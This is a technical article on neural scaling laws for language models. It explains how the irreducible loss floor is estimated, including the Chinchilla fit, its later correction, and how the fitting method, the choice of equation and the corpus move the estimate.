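Later in 2020, Henighan and colleagues, a team that overlapped with Kaplan's, added a constant, L∞, to the power law. They interpreted the constant as an estimate of the data's entropy, and the shrinking power-law term as an estimate of the KL divergence between data and model. Separating the two requires fitting a curve to the losses of many models, because a single model's loss gives only their sum.

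They fitted the formula to images, video, and mathematical problems, among other data. The constants, in nats per token, were:

| Data | Constant from model-size trend | Constant from compute trend | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.12 | 3.13 | 0.19 |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 2.64 | 2.64 | 0.16 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.20 | 2.21 | 0.10 |
| Video, in compressed form | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
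| Mathematics, harder than in training | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Language | None | None | 0.048 |

The floor estimate is most convincing for the smallest images. Each token is one colour value of one pixel, so an 8 × 8 image has 192 tokens. At a billion parameters, the formula gives a floor of 602 nats for the whole image and a reducible loss of only about 4 nats, or 0.02 nats per token. The curve had clearly flattened at that model size, so estimating the floor required little extrapolation.

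A separate fit to dataset size gave a floor of 599 nats per image, within 1% of the 602 from the fit to compute. For 16 × 16 images, the two fits gave 2,013 and 2,023. This agreement is good evidence that the constants for images are not artifacts of a single fit.

For language, Henighan and colleagues used results from GPT-3, OpenAI's family of language models with up to 175 billion parameters, but wrote that even these did not yet allow a meaningful estimate of the entropy of natural language. The loss was still falling along what looked like a straight line on logarithmic axes, and they could not locate the floor without a visible bend. Training of the largest models had also ended before their loss stopped falling. Image captions had the same problem, and the fits for caption text have no constant term either.

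One of their image experiments suggests that a model close to the floor can still have a lot to learn. They retrained their 32 × 32 image models to classify images. Above about 10 million parameters, the pixel-prediction loss was close to its floor and improved little, but the classification error kept falling along a power law. They concluded that the last few bits above the floor contain a great deal of important information about meaning.

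### The Chinchilla fit

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) published the first widely used floor for language in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. To learn how to divide a compute budget between model size and data, they trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The text was 45% web pages from MassiveWeb, 30% books, 10% news, 10% C4, 4% code and 1% Wikipedia. Because the models saw fewer tokens than the full dataset contained, the researchers could use training loss as an estimate of the loss on new text.

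Their formula starts from a comparison of three predictors. The ideal predictor, f\*, has the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve on this text. The predictor f_N is the best possible transformer with N parameters. The trained model, f_(N,D), is what one pass through D tokens actually produces. Its loss is

L(f_(N,D)) = L(f\*) + [L(f_N) − L(f\*)] + [L(f_(N,D)) − L(f_N)]

This is always true, because the added and subtracted losses cancel. The first bracket is the cost of having only N parameters, and the second is the cost of limited training. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that the first bracket shrinks as a power of N and the second as a power of D, which gives

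L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The extra loss from limited training could also depend on model size, but the formula does not account for this. Theory for simpler cases suggested exponents of about 1/2, though the researchers left both exponents free.

To fit the five constants, they compared the logarithm of each predicted loss with the logarithm of the measured one. The difference r is approximately the relative error, so r = 0.001 means that the prediction is off by 0.1%. Each run added a penalty, called the Huber loss:

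r²/2 if |r| ≤ 0.001, and 0.001 × (|r| − 0.0005) otherwise

This rule penalizes an error of 1% 19 times as much as an error of 0.1%, whereas ordinary squared error would penalize it 100 times as much. The rule therefore limits the influence of runs that fit badly, most of which used little compute. This makes sense for an extrapolation to large models, and the researchers found that looser settings predicted the larger runs poorly.

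An optimization program searched for the constants with the lowest total penalty, starting from each of 4,500 combinations to avoid getting stuck at a poor solution. It searched over the logarithm of E instead of E itself, so the fitted floor had to be positive, though it could be very close to zero.

The published result was

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

in nats per token. A later reanalysis, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), corrected the fit and got a higher floor.

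Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For the size term, 70 billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,868, and 406.4/4,868 = 0.083. For the data term, 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 is about 2,517, and 410.7/2,517 = 0.163. Adding the floor gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94 nats per token. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
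|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest size and dataset in the study | 70 million | 5 billion | 0.87 | 0.79 | 3.35 |
| Largest size and dataset in the study | 16 billion | 500 billion | 0.14 | 0.22 | 2.05 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's size and data | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.04 | 0.09 | 1.81 |
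| No limits | Infinite | Infinite | 0 | 0 | 1.69 |

Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, was trained with about the same compute as Chinchilla. Its size term is slightly smaller than Chinchilla's, but its data term is much larger, so the formula predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla.

According to this fit, 87% of Chinchilla's loss is irreducible. Increasing both model size and training data tenfold would take a hundred times the compute and reduce the total loss by only about 6%, but it would halve the reducible part, from 0.25 to 0.12.

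Estimating the floor from the fit required a long extrapolation. Even a run that combined the study's largest model with its largest dataset would have a predicted loss 0.36 nats above E, which is more than Chinchilla's entire reducible loss.

Rounding the constants also affects the predicted loss. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives them to more digits, with α = 0.3392, β = 0.2849 and E = 1.693. With these values, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.92 instead of 1.94, mainly because the data exponent is 0.2849 instead of 0.28. The difference is only 1% of the total loss but about 8% of the reducible loss.

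Hoffmann and colleagues' main result also weakens the estimate from the crossing lines. They found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so data grows as the square root of compute. Kaplan's data formula would then fall as C^(−0.048), almost parallel to the compute formula's C^(−0.050), and the lines would meet at a very different place, if at all.

### What leaving out the constant does

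In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that loss followed straight lines on log-log plots against scale, and they thought the floor was far below their losses. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that it was 87% of their best model's loss. The two studies used different text and tokenizers, so their losses aren't directly comparable. Even a large floor is hard to detect on a log-log plot, because the curve can look nearly straight over a limited range of scales.

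Suppose the true loss is 1.69 + 1.2/x^0.154, where x is compute relative to some starting point. (Hoffmann's constants imply the exponent 0.154 if compute is always split optimally between model size and data.) The loss is 2.89 at the start, 2.53 with ten times the compute and 2.28 with a hundred times. A pure power law through the first and last values gives 2.57 in the middle, only 1.4% too high. Ordinary variation between training runs could hide much of that error.

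The exponent of this pure power law is 0.051, a third of the true exponent. At a million times the starting compute, it predicts a loss of 1.42, which is below the floor. The true loss would be 1.83.

The exponent is too low because a pure power law measures how quickly the total loss falls in percentage terms, and the constant part doesn't fall at all. At any point on the curve,

apparent exponent = true exponent × (reducible loss / total loss)

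When a third of the loss is reducible, the apparent exponent is a third of the true one. The apparent exponent shrinks as the model approaches the floor, so the loss curve isn't a straight line on logarithmic axes. Someone who leaves out the constant term will underestimate how quickly scale removes the reducible loss and overestimate how far the total loss can fall.

Published exponents show the same gap. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveyed earlier work and found that nearly all studies using a pure power law got a compute exponent of about 0.05. Pearce and Song compare 0.057, one of Kaplan's values, with 0.155 from Hoffmann's original constants and 0.178 from the corrected ones.

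The missing constant explains only part of this difference. Pearce and Song started from the Chinchilla formula and calculated the exponent Kaplan's team would have found with smaller models, parameter counts that excluded embeddings, and no constant in the fit. The result roughly matched Kaplan's exponent.

Fitting both formulas to the same losses gives a cleaner comparison. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) fitted a pure power law to six models from Pythia, a series of public language models all trained on 300 billion tokens, and found an exponent of 0.083 for model size. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) added a constant and fitted the same data, which nearly doubled the exponent and reduced the mean squared error by almost a factor of ten.

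The improvement is probably real, although six points are not many. A useless third constant would typically remove only about a quarter of the squared error.

The constant in the Pythia fit includes the loss due to limited data as well as E, so it is not an estimate of the entropy. All six models had the same amount of training data, so even an infinitely large model in the series would still have that loss. In Hoffmann's formula, the loss is B/D^β, which is 0.25 nats at 300 billion tokens with the published constants.

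The fitted exponent and floor depend on each other, so an error in one causes an error in the other. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) tested this on models of text and images by fixing the floor at various values and refitting the other constants. Lowering the floor lowered every exponent.

### When E equals the entropy of text

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of text because the loss of their ideal predictor f\* is, by definition, the entropy given the context available to it. But they can't measure the loss of f\* directly, so they estimate E as the part of the loss that doesn't seem to shrink as N and D grow. This estimate equals the entropy only under several assumptions.

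Treating E as the entropy of text rests partly on the assumption from the first section that transformers would become perfect predictors with unlimited size and data. If they would not, E also includes their remaining error. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, a researcher's account of work on these laws, therefore describes the floor as containing at least the entropy.

A scaling-law fit can give a positive constant even when the true entropy is zero, as happened with Henighan and colleagues' mathematical problems. Each problem has one correct answer, so an ideal predictor would have no uncertainty about it, but the fits gave constants of 0.28 and 0.14 nats per token. The test problems were harder than the training problems, and the constants probably reflect the models' failure to generalize.

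The training text and the test text must therefore have the same statistics. When they differ, even a perfect model of the training text has an extra loss equal to the KL divergence between the two sources. Henighan and colleagues made this point about models trained on one collection of photographs and tested on another. Hoffmann and colleagues avoided the problem by using the loss on the training mixture, but their E applies to that mixture of web pages, books, news and code.

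E is also an average over every position in Chinchilla's 2,048-token window, including the first few, so it is at least as high as the entropy rate even if all the other assumptions hold.

The hardest assumption to check is that each power law continues unchanged from the measured range to infinity. Part of the loss might fall so slowly that it looks constant. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* proposes this explanation for the unexpected constant in its own curves. Networks trained on the signals of a small language model improved with an exponent of about 0.26, but on random noise the exponent was only 0.04. At that exponent, a thousandfold increase in scale reduces the loss by just 24%. If language contains patterns that models learn this slowly, a fit could attribute most of the resulting loss to E, and the estimated floor would be too high. If progress instead slows beyond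 the measured range, the estimate could be too low.

Barkeshli and colleagues make the more basic objection that natural language has no intrinsic entropy because no true model generates it. This is a fair objection to treating any figure as a constant of English, but it is less serious for a defined collection such as Hoffmann's mixture, where the question is how well someone could predict new text gathered in the same way.

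For their comparisons, Barkeshli and colleagues used the smallest constant in their fits as a stand-in for the entropy. On FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, it was 3.18 nats per token, nearly twice Hoffmann's E. The text and tokenizer were different, and the models were very small, with two to four layers and windows of 50 to 100 tokens, so they surely missed much of the structure in the text.

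The best evidence that these curves can be extrapolated comes from the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the fitted curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a private collection of code. This supports the formula over four orders of magnitude of compute, but only for the total loss. A curve with too high a floor and too steep an exponent can pass close to the same point, so a correct prediction does not show that the constant is the entropy.

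## How the fitting method and the equation move the floor

Hoffmann and colleagues published a floor of 1.69 nats per token in 2022, based on one analysis of their training runs. Other researchers have since fitted curves to many of the same runs and got floors from 1.46 to 1.91. All these estimates use the same text, tokenizer and models, so the spread comes from which runs the researchers kept, how they fitted the curve and which equation they chose.

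### Recovering the Chinchilla losses from a figure

DeepMind never released the losses themselves. *Chinchilla Scaling* describes how four researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs from a scatter plot in the 2022 paper. Each dot is one run. Its position gives the model's size and training compute, and its colour gives the final loss.

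The PDF stores every dot as a shape with exact coordinates and colour, which the researchers could read from the file. The recovered values still had some error. One axis had no tick marks, so the researchers assumed each label was centred on its value. The colour scale had only 256 shades for losses between 2 and 5, which limited the precision of each recovered loss to about 0.01 nats.

Five runs had losses up to 70% above those of other runs with similar compute. All five had trained on very little data for their size, less than 0.4 tokens per parameter. The researchers couldn't tell why the losses were so high, and they left these runs out of their main fit. They then fitted Hoffmann's equation, E + A/N^α + B/D^β, with the same penalty rule and the same grid of starting points:

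| Constant | Published in 2022 | Refit without the five runs | Refit with all 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (floor) | 1.693 | 1.817 ± 0.03 | 1.89 ± 0.04 |
| α (size exponent) | 0.339 | 0.348 ± 0.02 | 0.345 ± 0.02 |
| β (data exponent) | 0.285 | 0.366 ± 0.02 | 0.452 ± 0.05 |
| A | 406 | 482 ± 125 | 463 ± 145 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 ± 1,293 | 12,530 ± 61,650 |

The figures after ± are bootstrap standard errors. For the main fit, the researchers resampled their 240 runs with replacement 4,000 times, refitting the equation each time to see how much the constants varied.

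The main refit raises the floor by 0.12 nats, about four standard errors. Including the five runs it left out, 2% of the sample, raises the floor by another 0.07 nats. If those runs went wrong in training, the main refit's 1.82 is the better estimate. If they show how large models behave with scarce data, the equation is wrong in that region and neither estimate is very reliable.

### What went wrong in 2022

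Hoffmann and colleagues' program averaged the penalties over the runs instead of summing them. This kind of optimizer stops when another step would barely reduce the penalty, and averaging over 400 runs makes each reduction 400 times smaller, so the program stopped before reaching the best constants. Borgeaud, one of the lead authors, confirmed this after the first version of *Chinchilla Scaling* appeared.

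The early stop also explains why the 2022 paper's confidence intervals were so narrow. The paper reported that the best model size grows as compute to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. *Chinchilla Scaling* gives a standard error of about 0.018 for this exponent, which makes the interval about 50 times wider. An interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues also bootstrapped, but their optimizer barely moved from its starting point on each resample, so the fitted constants hardly varied.

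Separately, rounding the data exponent makes the data term 13% too large at 100 billion tokens, an error of about 0.04 nats. This error causes most of the visible mismatch between the published equation and the recovered losses. Even with the extra digits restored, the 2022 constants fit significantly worse than the new ones.

The corrected fit also agrees better with the rest of the 2022 study. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance of model size and data in two other ways, which led them to train Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter. Their published equation implies about 70 tokens per parameter, and the refit implies about 20. This agreement is good evidence for the new exponents but little evidence about the floor, because E has no effect on the best balance.

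Barkeshli and colleagues later refitted the equation to the same 240 recovered losses and again got 1.8172. This confirms the calculation, but any error in reading the figure would affect both fits equally.

### Why a different floor fits almost as well

A standard error of 0.03 is valid only if the equation holds exactly at every scale. Even then, the runs constrain the floor much less tightly than they constrain the losses, because a higher floor with steeper exponents gives nearly the same curve over the measured range.

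Suppose a curve has a floor of 1.69 nats, a loss of 2.30 at some level of compute, and a reducible loss that falls as compute to the power −0.155. A second curve passes through the same point with a floor of 1.82. Its reducible loss there is 0.48 nats instead of 0.61, so its exponent must be −0.197 for the loss to fall at the same rate at that point. The two curves give losses of 2.117 and 2.125 with ten times the compute, and 2.562 and 2.576 with a tenth of it. Over this hundredfold range, the curves differ by at most 0.014 nats, although their floors differ by 0.13.

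The published fits behave much the same way. The table gives the lowest loss each fit predicts for a given amount of compute (6 × parameters × tokens), using that fit's own best balance of model size and data.

| Compute (FLOPs) | 2022 fit, rounded | 2022 fit, full precision | Refit without the five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.99 | 2.92 | 2.93 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.60 | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| 10²¹ | 2.33 | 2.30 | 2.31 |
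| 10²² | 2.14 | 2.11 | 2.14 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.91 | 1.90 | 1.96 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.80 | 1.79 | 1.88 |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The full-precision fit and the refit differ by at most 0.03 nats up to about 10²² FLOPs, the compute used by the largest recovered runs. The gap then grows to 0.09 at 10²⁶ FLOPs and 0.12 in the limit. The fit with rounded constants happens to agree with the refit at 10²² FLOPs but is clearly too high at 10¹⁹.

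A calculation with three measurements shows how strongly the floor depends on small errors. If the reducible loss follows a power law, it shrinks by the same factor each time compute grows tenfold. For losses L₁, L₂ and L₃ at equally spaced powers of ten, (L₁ − E)(L₃ − E) therefore equals (L₂ − E)², and solving for the floor gives

E = (L₁L₃ − L₂²) / (L₁ + L₃ − 2L₂)

The refit's losses at 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOPs are 2.5534, 2.3055 and 2.1411, and the formula gives a floor of 1.82. A middle loss 0.01 higher would give 1.66, and one 0.01 lower would give 1.91. The floor is this sensitive because the formula's denominator measures the curve's bend, which is only 0.08 nats here, so a 0.01 error in one loss is a large error in the bend. Using 240 runs averages out much of the random error, but not an error that bends the whole curve, such as one caused by training small models with slightly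 worse settings than large ones.

### Equally good fits, different extrapolations

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how far apart the predictions of equally good fits can be. They used Hoffmann's equation on four sets of runs:

- 123 Chinchilla runs with up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, recovered from the 2022 paper's figures by Epoch AI and standardized in 2026 by Czech and colleagues.
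- 133 runs with up to 10²² FLOPs, read from the figures in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models.
- 149 runs with up to 3.8 × 10²² FLOPs, trained on the DCLM collection of web text.
- 81 runs with up to 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs from Delphi, an open suite of models.

On each set, they ran the usual optimizer from 3,125 starting points, using five values for each of the five constants, and recorded the lowest penalty it reached. They then looked for the constants that predicted the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the largest training compute while still fitting at least as well. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between these two fits by a factor of 14 on one set and 146 on another, with the other two sets in between.

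Some of this disagreement comes from poor optimization. The usual procedure reached penalties between 2% and 180% above the true minimum, and more curves meet a looser standard. This may be partly because Mlodozeniec and Frei averaged the penalty over runs and left the optimizer on its default settings, much like the setup that stopped too early in 2022. However, they found the extreme fits with a local search, which can miss even more extreme ones, so for the standard they set, the true ranges are at least as wide as the reported ones.

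To measure how far a fit is from the best one, they used a method called branch and bound. It begins by rewriting each power-law term so that raising any constant raises every prediction. The term A/N^α becomes C × r^s, where C is the term's value for the smallest model, r is e^(−α), and s is the logarithm of how many times larger the model is than the smallest one. The search then goes as follows:

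1. Take a box of possible constants, with a lowest and highest value for each. The lowest values together give the lowest possible prediction for every run, and the highest values give the highest.
2. Compare these ranges with the measured losses. If a box allows predictions from 2.20 to 2.35 for a run whose loss was 2.40, every fit in the box misses that run by at least 2%. Combining these unavoidable errors gives a penalty that no fit in the box can beat.
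3. Discard the box if that penalty is worse than the best fit found so far. Otherwise cut it in half and repeat.
4. Stop when no remaining box could improve on the best fit by more than a chosen tolerance.

This proves that the fit is within that tolerance of the best one in the region searched. With a modified search, Mlodozeniec and Frei can also prove limits on the predictions of all near-best fits at a larger scale. For equations with five constants, the modified search took too much computation at the precision they needed, so they have no such proof for the factors of 14 to 146.

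Mlodozeniec and Frei proved the limits for a simpler case, with ten artificial losses and the three-constant equation E + A/C^α, where C is compute. Two fits had penalties that differed by less than 0.12%, but their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 75. The researchers designed this example to be ambiguous, so fits to real data may differ less.

The example also shows that a provably good fit can have a badly wrong floor. The artificial losses were made by adding 2% noise to a curve that has no floor and whose exponent drops from 0.47 to 0.33 partway along. At 3 × 10²³ FLOPs, every fit within 1% of the best predicts a loss between 0.12 and 0.24, while the original curve gives 0.045. The fitted equation has only one exponent, so it can match the slower decline only by adding a floor. If language models' progress slows similarly at some scale, their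 fitted floors would be too high for the same reason.

Other conclusions from the Chinchilla runs are more secure than the floor estimate. Mlodozeniec and Frei cite a 2025 study by Schaeffer and colleagues, which found that the best ratio of training tokens to parameters is fairly insensitive to disputed details of the analysis. That ratio depends on how quickly the size and data terms shrink over the measured range, which the runs show directly, while estimating the floor requires extrapolating the curve beyond that range.

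### Equations that let size and data interact

Hoffmann's additive equation implies that a given increase in parameters lowers the loss by the same number of nats regardless of how much data the model was trained on. Several researchers have tested this assumption, and dropping it can change the estimated floor substantially.

Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each model size in the recovered Chinchilla data:

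L(D) = E_N + B_N/D^(β_N)

When all three constants can differ between model sizes, the average squared error is 0.000078, compared with 0.000477 for the single two-variable equation. Some improvement was inevitable with so many more constants, but the data exponent did seem to vary with model size, mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, while the two-variable equation gives 0.37 for every size.

Each E_N is the limit for only one model size, so these curves don't provide a floor for the text. Finding that floor would require a second extrapolation, to infinite model size, and there were too few runs with equal amounts of data to fit curves across model sizes. Barkeshli and colleagues also fitted the losses with a small neural network, which roughly halved the squared error on runs left out at random. Leaving out runs at random tests how well a method fills gaps between runs, so the lower error is little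 evidence of how well the network would predict larger runs. The network also has no constant that could serve as a floor.

Kaplan and colleagues had let size and data interact in their 2020 equation for the two together:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

Because of the outer exponent, the benefit of a larger model depends on how much data it has. The equation has no floor. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, combined it with Hoffmann's:

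L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

If k is 1, this is Hoffmann's additive equation. If k is below 1, extra parameters help more when the model has more data.

They first tested whether the benefit of extra parameters depends on the amount of data. To avoid assuming an equation, they estimated slopes of the loss among neighbouring runs, using 404 runs from Farseer, a public set of models with up to 6.4 billion parameters. The benefit grew with the amount of data across the whole range. An additive equation, which has separate terms for parameters and data, can't reproduce this, whatever form those terms take.

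Videau and colleagues then fitted both equations to the Farseer runs, a similar set of their own, and the recovered Chinchilla runs, each time holding back the largest runs to test predictions. The errors below are average percentage differences between predicted and measured loss, with the additive equation first and the coupled one second.

| Runs | Fitted k | Floor, additive | Floor, coupled | Error on larger models | Error on runs larger in both size and data |
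|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.77 | 1.91 | 1.85 | 1.16% / 1.28% | Not tested |
| Videau and colleagues' own | 0.31 | 1.75 | 1.14 | 0.83% / 0.39% | 5.17% / 0.70% |
| Farseer | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 1.48% / 0.47% | 2.46% / 2.31% |

(Farseer's losses are in bits per character, and the others are in nats per token.)

Switching from the additive to the coupled equation lowers the floor by 0.61 nats on their own runs and removes nearly all of it on Farseer. The floor again trades off against the exponents. On their own runs, the coupled equation's size term alone falls as N^(−0.23), compared with N^(−0.34) in the additive equation. Because it shrinks more slowly, the coupled equation's term accounts for loss that the additive equation assigns to the floor.

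Videau and colleagues point out that none of the runs are large enough for the loss to level off, so the data determine the total loss but not how much of it is irreducible. The Farseer result therefore doesn't mean that text has almost no entropy. On the Chinchilla runs, the coupling is weaker and the two equations predict about equally well, so there is little reason to prefer 1.85 to 1.91.

The evidence for the coupled equation is much stronger on their own runs. Its errors on the largest runs are about a seventh of the additive equation's, though that test included only three runs. Its floor also changed less when they fitted only the runs with small models or little data, rising from 1.14 to 1.18 while the additive floor rose from 1.75 to 2.16. A real constant shouldn't depend on which runs someone fits, so the additive 1.75 probably includes some loss that larger models would remove.

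The floors' error ranges don't reflect how much the estimate depends on the equation. Repeating the fit on different subsets of the original runs gave 1.75 ± 0.02 for the additive equation and 1.14 ± 0.06 for the coupled one. The difference of 0.61 is about ten times the larger uncertainty.

The Farseer runs came with their own equation, by Li and colleagues (2025):

L(N, D) = exp(a₁N^(a₂) + a₃) + exp(b₁N^(b₂) + b₃) × D^(−exp(c₁N^(c₂) + c₃))

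The first part is the loss a model of size N would have with unlimited data. The second part shrinks with more data, at a rate that depends on N. As N grows, the first part can level off at exp(a₃) or fall to zero, depending on the signs of a₁ and a₂, so the equation doesn't necessarily have a positive floor. Videau and colleagues list no floor for it.

The Farseer equation is hard to fit because it has nine constants, and its accuracy on larger runs is mixed. Its average error on the runs in the table's last column was 3.98% for Videau and colleagues' own set and 2.43% for the Farseer set. In another test, Videau and colleagues held back the eight Farseer runs that used the most compute at each of 14 ratios of tokens to parameters. The Farseer equation's average error on those runs was 0.80%, compared with 0.60% for the coupled equation and 2.34% for the additive one.

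### Adding a term for overfitting

A large model trained on little data can overfit, which means that it learns details of its training text that don't carry over to new text. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, included this in an equation that also covers training on the same data more than once:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^δ

D is the number of distinct training tokens, and T is the number of tokens seen, counting repeats. The three parts of h represent too little capacity, too little training, and overfitting. L₀ is the loss of a model that gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability, which is 10.37 nats for the Chinchilla runs. The loss approaches L₀ as h grows and equals E when h is zero. Increasing model size alone does not bring the loss down to E, because the overfitting term vanishes only if the data grows fast enough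 relative to model size.

Bryant and Liu fitted this equation to all 245 recovered Chinchilla runs and got a floor of 1.46. Their 95% bootstrap interval, 0.42 to 1.88, includes both the original 1.69 and the corrected 1.82.

The interval is so wide because each Chinchilla model saw its data only once. T and D are therefore the same number, so the fit can't separate the effects of too little training from those of overfitting. The overfitting term acted as a second data term. It hardly depended on model size and fell as D^(−0.18), while the original data term fell as D^(−1.3). At the centre of the data, the slower-falling term made up 64% of h, and the fit can shift a lot of loss between this term and the floor.

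The equation nevertheless predicted larger runs well. On roughly the tenth of the Chinchilla runs that used the most compute, which were held out of the fit, its typical error was 0.8%, compared with 1.5% for the Farseer equation and 2.3% for the additive one. On the runs with the most data, the errors were 0.8%, 1.3% and 2.7%, respectively. This measure of error gives more weight to large misses than the averages above do.

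Part of the advantage may come from the five odd runs, which Bryant and Liu kept. The additive equation fits those runs badly, and if they distort its curve, its predictions for large models become less accurate too. Still, the result weakens the case for a floor near 1.9, since an equation with a floor of 1.46 predicts the larger runs at least as well. Neither Bryant and Liu nor Videau and colleagues tested the other's equation, so their results don't show which equation is better.

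Some data barely constrain the floor. Bryant and Liu also fitted 238 runs from another study, all with about 900 million parameters or fewer. The best-fitting floor was zero, with a 95% interval of 0 to 2.17 nats per token.

### Experiments that would pin the floor down

The most useful experiments would train large models on large amounts of data, because only those runs reach a loss close to the floor. Bryant and Liu note that these are also the most expensive runs, which makes E the hardest constant in their equation to estimate.

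The three-point formula shows roughly how much such runs would help. With measurements at 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOPs, an error of 0.01 nats either way in the middle one gave floors between 1.66 and 1.91. With measurements at 10²⁰, 10²² and 10²⁴, the same error would give floors between 1.79 and 1.84. This assumes that a single power law holds over the whole range, and testing that would require at least one more measurement.

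A precise loss for Chinchilla, measured in the same way as the small runs, would help to choose between the two best-known fits. The full-precision 2022 constants predict 1.92 nats per token, and the refit predicts 1.97. But this one measurement couldn't show which equation is right, because a coupled curve with a much lower floor could pass through the same point.

Runs that use less compute can help determine the equation. Training small models on a lot of data and larger models on little shows whether size and data interact. Videau and colleagues recovered nearly the same coupled curve from such runs with a fifth to a tenth of the compute. Training on the same data several times, and training models of different sizes on small datasets, would distinguish overfitting from too little training. Knowing those terms better would limit how much of the remaining loss could shift into or out of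 the floor.

Repeating some runs with different random seeds would show how much of the scatter is noise. In the four sets that Mlodozeniec and Frei studied, each loss comes from a single training run, and their analysis doesn't account for the variation between repeats. Publishing losses as numbers would also remove the error from reading colours off a plot.

Researchers could also test the whole procedure on artificial text whose entropy they know. Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers on random walks, which are sequences of steps between linked points in a network. When each step is equally likely to take any available link, the entropy rate can be calculated from the number of links at each point. They used these walks to study where scaling exponents come from, but similar data could show how close each equation's fitted floor comes to the true entropy rate and how often the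 floor's confidence interval contains that rate.

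## How the fitted floor changes with dataset, tokenizer and architecture

The floors from 1.46 to 1.91 nats per token all came from the Chinchilla runs, which used one mixture of text, one tokenizer and one kind of network. Changing any of these changes the fitted floor. The floor can differ because the new text is more or less predictable, or only because the unit or the model's limitations have changed.

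### Five corpora and two training grids

Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, trained about 1,900 small models on five corpora, all with the same architecture and tokenizer. The corpora were C4; Wikipedia; RedPajama, which mixes web pages with books, code and other sources; peS2o, a collection of scientific papers; and Cosmopedia, which contains AI-written textbooks, articles and stories.

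The runs followed two designs. The fixed-ratio design set each model's training data in proportion to its size, using 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The grid design combined ten model sizes with 12 amounts of data, from about 10 million to 276 million tokens.

The fixed-ratio design makes the constants hard to separate. If every run uses k tokens per parameter, then D = kN, and Hoffmann's equation becomes

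L = E + A/N^α + B/(kN)^β

When α and β are equal, the last two terms merge into (A + B/k^α)/N^α, and runs at a single multiple k cannot separate the loss due to limited model size from the loss due to limited data, however many there are. Runs at several multiples help, but they still cover only a narrow range of combinations of model size and data.

The models made three passes through their training text. The first two columns of floors below come from Hoffmann's equation, fitted to the training loss on the third pass. The last two come from a variant that discounts repeated tokens, fitted to all three passes. All floors are in nats per token.

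| Corpus | Fixed ratios | Grid | Fixed ratios, repeated-data equation | Grid, repeated-data equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.41 | 1.13 | 3.09 | 0.00 |
| Cosmopedia | 1.37 | 1.17 | 1.75 | 0.62 |
| peS2o | 2.12 | 0.00 | 2.27 | 0.00 |
| RedPajama | 2.40 | 0.24 | 2.16 | 0.00 |
| Wikipedia | 1.86 | 0.00 | 1.54 | 0.00 |

C4 has a floor of 0.41 in the first column and 3.09 with the other equation. The other floors in the first column range from 1.37 for Cosmopedia to 2.40 for RedPajama. Their ranking seems plausible, with AI-written textbooks the most predictable and a varied mixture the least. In the grid design, the Hoffmann floors for peS2o and Wikipedia fall to zero, the lowest value the fit allowed.

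Fits to the grid predicted held-out runs more accurately than fits to the fixed ratios in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons. That doesn't make their floor more accurate, because a floor of zero can't be right for new text that a model reads through a short window.

The models were too small to come near any floor. The fixed-ratio constants for RedPajama give a predicted loss of 4.2 nats for a model with 55 million parameters and 276 million training tokens, about the largest in the fitted range. That is 1.8 nats above the floor, compared with 0.36 nats for the largest model size and dataset in Hoffmann's study. The fixed-ratio fits also show the trade-off between floor and exponent. The floor rises with the size exponent, which is 0.16 for C4, 0.47 for Cosmopedia, 0.57 for peS2o and 0.71 for RedPajama.

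Kricheli and colleagues also repeated the Wikipedia runs with less precise 16-bit arithmetic. The fixed-ratio floor fell from 1.86 to zero, and the grid floor rose from zero to 0.76. The text was the same, so these changes don't reflect any difference in its entropy. Using the training loss from a third pass is another problem, because a model may have memorized some of the text by then.

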